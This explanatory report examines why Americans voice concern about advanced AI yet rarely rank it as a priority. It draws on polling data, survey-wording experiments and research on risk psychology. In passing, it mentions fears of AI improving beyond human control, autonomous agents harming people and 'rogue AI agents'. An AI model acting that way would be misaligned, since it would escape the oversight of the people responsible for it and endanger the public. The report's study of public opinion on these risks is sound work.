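# Why Public Attention to Advanced AI Stays Low

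## What counts as public attention, and who is raising the alarm

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence able to do most intellectual work as well as people or better, together with the systems now approaching that level. Some writers call it transformative AI because of its expected effect on society. Its developers already use it for much of their own work. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that at Anthropic, a leading AI company, AI wrote over 80% of approved computer code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Many researchers who study or build these systems say the systems could transform society or endanger it. Most Americans share the worry when pollsters ask about it, but few raise it themselves.

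### The experts' warning

The best-known warning is a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). The *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

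The statement was partly an attempt to address the lack of attention. Its organisers thought that people who feared the worst found it hard to say so, and they wanted worried experts to know how many others shared their concern. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, compared the situation to the time before COVID-19, when the public had not been thinking about pandemics either.

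Later warnings have been more specific, and more of them come from inside the industry. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of the companies building the most capable models wrote that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They saw a real risk that AI would then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not ask for a halt. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

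In the autumn of 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic (Chivers, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026), and more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026). Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but the people sounding the alarm include several who run the leading laboratories.

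### Five things that attention can mean

"Attention" is a loose word, and the claim that the public pays little of it to AI can be true in one sense and false in another. It helps to keep five senses apart:

- Awareness: whether people have heard of something.
- News coverage: how much space and prominence news organisations give it.
- Concern: how worried people say they are when someone asks them about it directly.
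- Salience: how high people rank it against other issues.
- Action: what people do about it, such as writing to a representative, giving money, protesting or changing their vote.

Political scientists also use "salience" to mean the attention an issue gets from politicians and other important actors. *Political Ideology and Issue Importance* distinguishes this from the importance an issue has for an individual, which surveys of the public measure.

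Denise, a hypothetical dental receptionist in Ohio, uses a chatbot to draft awkward emails, and her local station ran two items on AI this week, so awareness and coverage are both high. When a pollster asks whether she worries that AI could threaten human survival, she says, after some thought, that she is somewhat concerned. If the pollster had first asked her to name the country's most important problem, she would have immediately said grocery prices. She has never written to her congressman about AI and did not think about it when she voted. These responses are consistent, and a newspaper could accurately report either that Denise is worried about AI or that she does not regard it as a priority.

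The same split appeared earlier in public reactions to the nuclear threat. In her review *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, the psychologist Susan Fiske wrote that the average adult believed such a war would be horrific but showed relatively little feeling about it and did little.

### Asking people to name a problem

The standard measure of salience is the "most important problem" question, which George Gallup devised in the 1930s. The wording in Gallup (2026) is "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, and the question is useful because it doesn't suggest an answer, so anyone who says "AI" has raised the subject unprompted. For the same reason, it records only what comes to mind in the few seconds before the respondent speaks.

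The question asks about this country today, and that wording also steers people's answers in a way that matters for a danger like advanced AI. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) tested how much the wording changes the answers. In September 2009, they asked each of 906 American adults one of four versions of the question, chosen at random, and counted the first problem each person named.

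| What the question asked about | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| The country, today | 49% | 1% |
| The world, today | 32% | 7% |
| The world, in the future | 21% | 14% |
| The world, in the future, if nobody stops the problem | 10% | 25% |

The last version includes its condition for optimists, who think a problem is grave but expect society to solve it. Mentions of global warming and the environment rose from 2% to 21% in a telephone survey and from 1% to 21% in an online one. So the same population, in the same month, can rank an issue at the bottom under the usual question and at the top under another. These experiments concerned climate, but advanced AI shares the features that hid climate from the standard question, since it is also worldwide and most of the harm lies ahead. The longer wording also biases answers, because it invites people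 to think of remote dangers. Mentions of overpopulation, for example, went from 0% to 5%.

There is a further difficulty in the phrase "important problem". Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that it mixes two things. An issue is important to someone who gives it a lot of weight in judging politicians. It is a problem when that person is not getting what she wants. In its simplest form, his score for each issue multiplies the two:

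score = b × |S − Q|

Here b is the weight a person gives the issue (her weights add up to 1), S is what she wants, and Q is what policy or conditions deliver. When polled, she names the issue with the highest score.

Suppose Denise gives AI a weight of 0.4, more than anything else, and gives prices and health care 0.3 each. Nothing terrible involving AI has happened to her, so on a ten-point scale her gap for AI is only 4, while it is 8 for prices and 5 for health care. Multiplying each weight by its gap gives 1.6 for AI, 2.4 for prices and 1.5 for health care, so she says "prices". If inflation eases and the gap for prices shrinks to 5, the score for prices drops to 1.5 and her answer becomes AI, although she has not changed her mind about AI. These numbers are invented, but Wlezien found that people do behave this way. Between 1973 and 2000, mentions of the economy rose when economic indicators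 worsened. In the decades before 1973, mentions of the economy and of foreign affairs also tended to move in opposite directions. A low figure for AI therefore partly reflects what else is on people's minds, and people are less likely to name a danger that lies mostly in the future because it creates only a small gap today.

Replacing "problem" with "issue" in the survey question does not solve this. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared the two wordings and found that they produced very similar answers. They concluded that researchers still lacked a good measure of importance.

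Coders then sort the replies into categories. A man who fears that software will take his job may say "jobs", and the coder will file his answer under unemployment. The Economist/YouGov (2026) sorted the answers to its October poll into 17 named categories, none of which was AI, and put 2% of answers into "other". Broader categories also produce larger percentages. Inflation reached 22% in that poll. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* analyzed the separate terms people used in earlier surveys, and inflation was the most frequent, though only 6.1% to 7.5% of respondents mentioned it. Small percentages are normal on a question like this, but they are also imprecise, since 1% of a thousand-person sample is ten people.

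### Lists and direct questions

Pollsters can instead read out a list of answers. Respondents then don't have to recall an answer themselves, and fewer of them refuse or leave the question blank, as Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* notes. But the list also affects which answers people give. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. Of those who heard the economy offered as one of five options, 58% chose it, compared with 35% of those who had to supply their own answer. According to Pew's *Writing Survey Questions*, 43% of the people who answered freely gave a reply that was not on the list, as did only 8% of those who heard the list.

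A list of survey answers can inflate concern about the problems it includes and hide concern about those it leaves out. Ferrario and Stantcheva give this as a reason for preferring open questions in *Eliciting People's First-Order Concerns*. Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026) charts 13 national problems that Americans rated in April 2026, and AI is not one of them.

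Rating problems is also much easier than choosing among them. In that April survey, 73% of adults called the affordability of health care a very big problem, but in the same month 3% named health care in answer to the open question, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table. The figures come from different kinds of question, and both can be right, because a person who rates a list may call every item on it a very big problem. The political scientists Alexander Kustov and James Dennison make this point in a 2024 explainer for Good Authority, and add that people can think hard about only a handful of issues at a time.

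Direct questions about worry go furthest in the same direction, because they ask for a reaction to a single subject with nothing to weigh it against. When Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about AI as a threat to human survival, 73% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned. Respondents can say this without caring about AI more than about rent, or thinking about it again after the call.

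Agree-or-disagree questions have an extra bias because some people tend to agree with any statement they hear, a tendency that Pew's guide says is stronger among less educated and less informed respondents. This bias matters for the best-known poll about the 2023 extinction statement. In July of that year, YouGov read the exact statement to 1,001 American voters on behalf of the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, and 70% agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares that result with a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, of whom about 40% agreed with the same statement. The gap is consistent with automatic agreement, though students differ from voters in many other ways, and a year had passed. The 70% result shows that most voters did not find the idea absurd, but it cannot show that they had been worrying about it.

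### Counting stories, searches and deeds

Researchers can measure news coverage by counting the stories that mention artificial intelligence, but the count depends heavily on the search terms. Unless the researcher sorts the stories by hand, an article about a chipmaker's share price adds as much to the total as one about losing control of AI, and a paragraph on an inside page adds as much as a front-page lead. The count also doesn't show whether anybody read the stories. Page views are a closer measure of readership, though people may click on a story only because it has a good headline.

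Search data are useful because they record what people do when they are not being polled. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 statement and the international summit that followed it. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides involving chatbots. The paper, whose authors work on public campaigns, concludes that warnings of extinction do not mobilise people. The low number of searches for "AI extinction" is weak evidence for that, because the phrase is an odd thing to type and worried people would use other words. The jump in searches for "AI regulation" is better evidence because it is a change in the use of a single phrase over time.

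Action is the kind of public attention that is hardest to capture in a survey, and perhaps the kind politicians notice most. Kustov and Dennison describe "issue publics", small groups who care intensely about one subject, turn out to vote on it, give money and write letters. Such groups can block policies that most people support. One percent of American adults is more than two and a half million people, and if they were all organised, a member of Congress would not mistake that one percent for indifference. But the percentage alone doesn't show whether the few people in the sample who gave that answer belong to a committed movement or had just happened to read something on the subject that morning.

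### The puzzle

People who build advanced AI warn that it could endanger humanity, and nearly three-quarters of Americans say this possibility concerns them. Yet in Gallup's table for autumn 2026, only 1% named the advance of computers and technology as the country's most important problem.

Some of that gap comes from the questions themselves, as the climate experiments suggest. The danger may also be too abstract to picture, and people don't see much of the AI they rely on. There may have been no single disaster that everyone noticed at once. People may be tired of technology stories and of warnings that came to nothing, or prices and wars may take up all their attention. How newsrooms choose what to cover may also matter. Party leaders may have given voters little reason to take up the subject, and a voter who hears experts disagree and sees nothing useful to do may reasonably give AI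 a low priority.

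## How much attention advanced AI receives now

Almost every American adult has heard of AI, so a lack of basic awareness doesn't explain why it isn't among people's priorities. When Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults for Pew Research Center in June 2025, 95% had heard at least a little about it. Someone who had only seen an advertisement for a chatbot could give that answer, though, and presumably far fewer people know that the leading companies expect to automate their own research. People may also overrate what they know. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a gap between how much Americans know about AI and how much they think they know.

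### What people say about the danger when pollsters ask

In three national polls from September 2026 that asked about AI directly, most Americans were wary of it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. They are hopeful about scientific advances and want to slow AI development but not stop it.

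The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) answered "too quickly".

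The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. It polled 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Because the phrase is hedged twice, someone who puts the odds at one in a hundred can honestly say she is concerned. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of registered voters by the magazine The Argument from May and June, in which 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The two polls differ in date and population, but much of the gap between 73% and 27% is probably because people can worry about a possibility without expecting it.

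Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. These are strong preferences, though it takes little effort to express them to a pollster.

Quinnipiac polled just after public warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised its figures. Answers to another of its questions suggest that the effect was small. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September.

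The wording of a poll question about AI affects the answers more than a few weeks of news does. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a presentation by the polling firm Blue Rose Research with surveys up to March 2026, includes two questions about optimism that look nearly interchangeable. On AI's long-term impact on society, 39% were pessimistic and 18% optimistic, but on its "future development", 41% were pessimistic and 44% optimistic. In the same presentation, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year for any reason. If these answers reflected only estimates of risk, the second figure would be at least as high as the first, because it includes jobs lost to AI. Mentioning AI seems to add some worry of its own.

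So any single figure for concern could be far off. The general finding that people are concerned is more reliable, because it appears under several wordings and from pollsters with different clients. In Blue Rose's surveys, 57% said AI was moving too fast. The Washington Times (2026) reports an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, from late February and early March, in which 57% thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite.

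### A jump in 2023, then movement under a flat line

Pew has asked the same question every year since 2021, which makes it the best guide to how concern has changed. In the wording that Pew Research Center (2026) gives, people say whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, published the latest results in August, but the interviews with 3,488 adults took place from 22 to 28 June, so the events of that autumn had no influence on them. This is the percentage who were more concerned than excited:

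| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed within two points of that level since. ChatGPT's first full year of public use and the extinction statement both fell in 2023, so annual data can't separate their effects. A natural guess is that ChatGPT caused most of the rise, because Pew asks about daily life, and the answers reflect concerns about homework and customer service at least as much as the loss of control over advanced AI.

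Average concern about AI has stayed flat since 2023 because opposite changes among age groups have cancelled out. Concern rose 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Rutgers found a similar split between political parties. Overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed between late 2024 and August 2026, when it stood at 46%, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. A steady national average is therefore poor evidence that people have made up their minds about AI or stopped thinking about it.

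Concern has risen more recently on questions closer to people's own lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most among young adults. Jobs are a large part of the concern. McClain and Park report that 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

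Far fewer people expect to lose out themselves. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier but still well under half the share who foresee losses for the country. The comparison is rough because the two questions cover different periods and groups of people, but it suggests that many Americans see AI as a serious problem for someone else, or for later.

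### Few people put AI first

Polls find much less attention to AI when people have to choose between it and other subjects. The size of the drop depends on how many subjects each person may choose, as five polls from 2026 show.

In October, 1% of respondents to Gallup's open question named technology, the nearest category to AI, as a problem. The share was this low even though respondents could name more than one problem, and some do (the answers in Gallup's July table add up to 133%).

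In July, Pew asked 2,779 registered voters to name the one issue they would most like to hear congressional candidates in their district discuss. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) lists every answer that reached 4%, and AI is not among them. After the midterm elections of 3 November, Brent Buchanan, chief executive of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, described his own results at a public discussion and called AI "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

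The Argument's poll let 3,008 registered voters choose two issues instead of one. AP-NORC polled 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October, with a margin of error of 3.9 points. In that poll, people could count several issues among the most important in their vote, EconoTimes reports.

| Poll | What the respondent had to choose | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, October | Most important problem, in own words | 1% (technology) |
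| Daniller and colleagues, July | One issue for candidates to discuss, in own words | Below 4% |
| Cygnal, November | What drove the vote, from a list | 1% |
| The Argument, May–June | Top two issues | 6% |
| AP-NORC, October | Issues among the most important to the vote | 35% |

The poll in the last row suggests that the public does not ignore AI entirely, since 35% of adults count it among the most important issues in their vote. But AI trails far behind the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%). The five shares add up to 337%, so the average person gave top importance to more than three of these issues. The poll therefore shows that about a third of Americans include AI in a long list of issues that matter to them.

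AI can score low on an open question because people don't think of it in time, or because of how coders sort the answers. Cygnal's poll listed AI as an option and respondents still passed over it, so forgetfulness and coding can't explain the result. The figure is a single rounded number from a remark Buchanan made on a panel, but it agrees with Gallup's. Cygnal's respondents weren't indifferent to AI, though. When asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, alongside health insurers and drug companies.

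In AP-NORC's September poll, eight in ten adults also said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority in the government's approach to AI. This doesn't show that salience is high, because respondents were rating a priority within AI policy, not comparing AI policy with other concerns such as the price of petrol.

Blue Rose ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in early 2026 and found that it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. A rank shows the order of issues but not the distance between them, and an issue that starts near the bottom has the most room to rise. About nine months later, AI was still at 1% on Gallup's question, so any importance it had gained had not yet made it an issue that many people thought of first.

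Congressional staff also see AI as a low priority for voters. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. The AI figure was similar for Democratic (7%) and Republican (5%) staff.

### Expecting extinction and ranking something else

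Perhaps the gap between worry and priority exists because most people who say they are concerned are not very worried, while the few who really expect a catastrophe do rank AI high. The Argument's poll provides a test of this explanation, because the same voters answered both questions between 29 May and 3 June 2026.

The magazine found that 27% of respondents thought extinction from AI likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. It also found that 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. By subtraction, 2% did both, 4% put AI in their top two without thinking extinction likely, and 69% did neither.

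| | AI in top two | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 2 in 27 voters who expect AI to wipe out humanity (7.4%) called it a top issue, compared with about 4 in 73 other voters (5.5%). That expectation seems to make a voter hardly any more likely to prioritize AI, which is remarkable if the result holds.

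But the published figures are rounded to whole numbers. The 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the 25% anything from 24.5% to 25.5%, so the share who did both could be as low as 1% or as high as 3%. At 1%, about 4% of believers ranked AI, compared with 6% or 7% of other voters. At 3%, about 11% of believers did, compared with 3% to 5% of the others. With rounding alone, believers could have been anywhere from half as likely to three times as likely as other voters to rank AI. Sampling error widens the range further, since 2% of this sample is only about 60 people.

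Even at the most favourable end of the range, 89% of the people who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two issues. This contradicts the theory that people who think extinction likely and people who rank other issues higher are two separate groups.

These numbers suggest that a campaign that changes only what people believe about the danger would probably do little to change how they rank it. Suppose the share of voters who expect extinction doubled from 27% to 54%, and the new believers ranked AI as the old ones do. The share ranking AI in their top two would rise from 6% to about 6.5%, and to no more than about 8% under the most favourable rounding. New believers might rank AI differently, though, particularly if some event had convinced them.

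About two-thirds of the people who ranked AI didn't expect extinction, although rounding makes that fraction uncertain. The trend in worries about work suggests that many of these people had jobs in mind.

The phrase "don't care" in the poll's title overstates its results. With only two slots, a voter may have ranked AI third. She may think extinction is likely but far off, or likely whatever Congress does. Some respondents may also have answered "likely" to express dislike of AI companies, without having formed any real expectation. The results can't be used to distinguish these possibilities, which have very different implications.

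### Other countries

*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed than in the United States. If concern about an issue were enough to make it a priority, the United States would be one of the likelier countries to place AI near the top of a list of public priorities.

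The widest comparison of national priorities is Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), which covers 107 countries and areas. The economy, work, governance and safety lead the answers. Gallup concludes that people's day-to-day experiences shape national concerns more than external indicators do on their own. The study is better at showing people's main concerns than at measuring concern about AI, because Gallup sorted the answers into 12 broad categories, and a fear of losing one's job to AI would probably count as work. The answers also predate the warnings of 2026, since Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each country between March and October 2025.

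Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that politics ranked as the most important problem in only nine countries, including the United States. Taiwan was the only place where a significantly larger share of people named it than in the United States. Axios connects this with growing pressure from China, which doesn't recognise Taiwan as a country. If that is the reason, Taiwan is relevant to AI because it shows that a population can rank a disaster that has not happened as its top problem. However, the threat from China has a name, a location and a long history, which advanced AI mostly lacks. "Politics" is also a broad category, and some Taiwanese respondents may have been tired of their own parties.

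### Which kinds of attention are low

News organisations are paying attention to AI. CBS News, the Associated Press and Quinnipiac all polled on it within a few weeks of each other in the autumn of 2026. Newsweek has an AI editor, and around the midterms it published a scorecard of lawmakers' positions on AI and held a discussion called "The AI Election". These examples suggest regular coverage, but they don't show how much of it concerns advanced AI rather than share prices and electricity bills. Trippenbach and colleagues found that few people search for "AI extinction", though worried people may use other words.

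People's actions are divided in the same way. Almost nobody based their vote for Congress on AI, but on the same day the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Mills. Voters will act on AI when the issue is a data centre near their homes and they can vote on it directly.

The public is aware of AI in general and concerned about it. Every year since 2023, about half of adults have told Pew that AI makes them more concerned than excited. But few people treat it as a priority. AI is the top issue for about one American in a hundred and a top-two issue for about one in sixteen, and the share reaches a third only when people can choose many issues. AI also seems to get little attention in online searches and in voting in national elections, at least when the danger is catastrophe rather than jobs or data centres. The puzzle is why so many people worry about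 AI but so few make it a priority, even among those who say they expect the worst.

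## Abstraction: a danger that is hard to picture

One explanation for the gap between worry and priority is that people can't picture the danger. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. The largest effects of advanced AI lie in the future, are uncertain, and have no clear image attached to them.
2. People give less weight to dangers they cannot picture.
3. So they rank advanced AI low, even when they accept that it is dangerous.

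The first step is truer of catastrophe than of AI in general. Anyone can picture losing a job, and a data centre is a building in a particular place. But as Trippenbach and colleagues point out in defending this explanation, no one has ever been outcompeted by a superintelligent machine or taken apart by swarms of microscopic machines.

The second step is ambiguous, because giving a danger "less weight" can mean thinking it less likely or feeling it less. Denise, the dental receptionist, thinks an AI catastrophe is quite possible but goes months without thinking about it. Her brother Ray thinks it is the plot of a film. Both would tell Gallup that the country's problem is prices. A good explanation of the risk might change Ray's answer, but Denise has already accepted the explanation. Some of the psychology behind the abstraction argument is about what people judge likely, which is relevant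 to Ray, and some is about what they feel, which is relevant to Denise. Her case seems to be common, since most of the people who told The Argument that extinction was likely still left AI out of their top two issues.

### Four kinds of distance

The best-known account of why far-off things seem abstract is construal level theory, in which a construal is the way a person represents something in her mind. In *Temporal Construal*, Trope and Liberman (2003) proposed that the further away an event is in time, the more people think of it in terms of a few general features that give its gist or purpose. As it gets closer, they think more about details, circumstances and means. A year ahead, people would think of giving a dollar to a homeless person on the New York subway late at night as "helping another person". Trope and Liberman suggest that people learn this habit because details about future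 events usually arrive late, and keep it even when they have the details.

*Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) extended the idea to four kinds of distance, all measured from oneself, here and now:

- Time: how far in the future or past something is.
- Space: how far away it is.
- Social distance: whether it happens to oneself, to similar people or to strangers.
- Likelihood: whether it is real or probable, or only hypothetical.

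An AI catastrophe could be distant in all four ways. The polls on jobs give some evidence of social distance, since far more people expected job losses in the country than feared for their own jobs.

The theory supports the abstraction argument less than it seems to. Trope and Liberman argue that distance makes people give less weight to details and more to the gist, not that distant things matter less. In one of their examples, a student peeks at a neighbour's exam paper. From a distance the act is just "cheating", and it should seem worse. The gist of the danger from advanced AI is "the end of humanity", which is about as bad as a gist can be, so by this reasoning distance should make the danger weigh more.

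Older research on how people discount future outcomes, which Trope and Liberman review, doesn't explain much either. In studies with money, people discounted losses less steeply than gains, and large rewards less steeply than small ones. Human extinction is very different from a delayed payment, but if the same pattern held, people would discount such a large loss less steeply than most other outcomes. One hypothesis in the review does fit Denise, which is that distance weakens outcomes people respond to with feeling faster than those they respond to with reasoning. She would then keep her judgement that the danger is real but lose most of the fear.

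A more basic problem with construal level theory is that its central effect has mostly failed to replicate. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by 78 laboratories on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Participants imagined everyday actions as close or distant, for example as happening tomorrow or next year. For each action, they chose between an abstract description of its purpose and a concrete description of how it is done. Locking a door could be described as securing the house or as putting a key in the lock. The table shows how much more often people in the distant condition chose the abstract description, in standard deviations.

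| Kind of distance | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | no direct original | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | no direct original | 0.03 |

People imagining next year chose an average of 9.4 abstract descriptions out of 19, and people imagining tomorrow chose 9.1. The result for social distance was the opposite of what was predicted, because the abstract descriptions also tended to be more flattering and participants described people close to them more kindly. When Calderon and colleagues allowed for this, the effect disappeared.

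The manipulation had worked, since people rated the distant versions as far more distant. Questionnaire scores had also shifted strongly in earlier tests where people were told to think abstractly. The questionnaire covers only one aspect of abstraction, the contrast between why and how, so an effect might still show up on other measures. But a process that is supposed to be fundamental to human thought should have been easier to see in a sample this large.

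The abstraction argument can still be made without construal level theory, but in a different form. If distance hardly makes things abstract, AI catastrophe must be hard to picture for some other reason, most obviously that nobody has seen anything like it. A car crash next year is easy to imagine, but an AI takeover tomorrow would be no easier to imagine than one in 2040.

### What comes to mind

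Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appeared more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, and a typical text has twice as many words with K third as with K first. But words are easier to think of by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 people judged the first position more likely for most of the letters.

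The same shortcut may distort people's views of what kills them. Read the Sequences' *Availability* describes a 1978 study in which people thought accidents caused about as many deaths as disease, when disease caused about sixteen times as many. People probably talk more about fatal accidents than about deaths from disease.

When an event has no precedent, there are no instances to recall. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people then try to construct a story leading from the present to the event, and judge it impossible or very unlikely if no reasonable story occurs to them. This is a good description of Ray, who can't think of a way to get from a chatbot to a catastrophe. The paper cites a 1962 study of flood plains, where managers seemed to worry only about losses up to those of the worst flood they had recently experienced. Its ideas about unique events are its least tested part, and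 Tversky and Kahneman present them as speculation. The ten experiments concern things like letters, word pairs and committee sizes.

Tversky and Kahneman thought in 1973 that many of their readers would have found an accidental nuclear war more likely after seeing a vivid film about one. The many films about murderous machines should do the same for AI catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that *The Matrix* and *Terminator* help people imagine a loss of control, but worry that they make it seem like something from a world of superhero villains. Tversky and Kahneman also suggested that one compelling scenario makes it harder to think of others. So people can picture an AI catastrophe, but the fictional picture may make less theatrical versions harder to imagine.

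If Ray's problem is the lack of a plausible story, hearing one should change his estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* offers a rough test. It surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk about existential risk from AI, which included a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of that risk, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and people who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less. Availability would predict both results, but a talk contains arguments as well as stories, and a before-and-after survey can't separate their effects. An audience with a median estimate of 50% before the talk is also far from typical. Still, the result suggests that disbelief can weaken in one evening, at least among people interested enough to attend.

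Tversky and Kahneman defined availability as a way of judging likelihood, so it doesn't explain why Denise doesn't name AI when Gallup calls. The idea could be extended to her, since a danger without examples may come to mind too slowly for her to name it. But AI did no better in Cygnal's poll, which listed it as an option, so slow recall can explain only part of the gap.

### Straight lines and doublings

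People also tend to underestimate anything that grows by multiplication, an error known as exponential growth bias. Suppose a quantity doubles every year, and someone has seen it go from 1 to 2 to 4. It rose by 2 in the last year, so she expects it to keep rising by 2 a year. She predicts it will reach 20 in eight years, but it will actually reach 1,024.

The error is even larger for dates. If the quantity becomes dangerous at 1,000, it reaches that level in year 10, but her straight line doesn't reach it until year 500. She could accept every claim about the danger and still conclude that it is a problem for her distant descendants. She would then believe in the danger without being moved by it, even if there were nothing wrong with her capacity to feel.

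Tversky and Kahneman found a similar error when they gave people five seconds to estimate a product. The median guess was 512 among people who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and 2,250 among people who saw the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. People seem to multiply the first few numbers and extrapolate from there, so they expect a sequence that starts small to stay small. Trippenbach and colleagues cite later work that found the bias even in highly educated people who knew about it.

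They argue that the bias makes rapid AI progress feel unrealistic, which is why *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, got press attention but did little to move the public. Nobody has tested this directly. The bias distorts the forecasts of people who are looking at a trend, and most people have probably never seen a graph of AI capabilities. The public also does not seem to think AI is moving slowly, since most adults told AP-NORC the opposite. Still, people can find the pace too fast without realizing how much faster it could get. A straight line may also be the better guess, because real doublings eventually stop.

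### Dread

Research on how people perceive risk seems to contradict the abstraction argument. In the 1970s and 1980s the psychologist Paul Slovic and others asked people to rate hazards on several scales, an approach that Slovic's article *Perception of risk* (1987) made widely known. *High impact low probability events* describes two main factors that emerged from the ratings. "Dread risk" combines fear, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair division of risks and benefits. "Unknown risk" covers new hazards that people can't observe and whose harm is delayed. People find hazards that score high on both factors very threatening.

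Advanced AI, as the experts who signed the extinction statement describe it, would be high on both. By this account, the features that are supposed to make people neglect AI should make them more afraid of it. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* tells journalists that the harder a risk is to understand, the more it tends to frighten people, and that invisibility makes the fear worse.

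This is a serious objection to the claim that people can't fear what they can't picture, and the high concern in the polls supports it. It is weaker against the claim that people don't prioritize what they can't picture, because in studies of dread the researcher names the hazard and the participant rates it. The ratings therefore predict what people will say about AI when asked, but are little evidence of whether they would raise it themselves.

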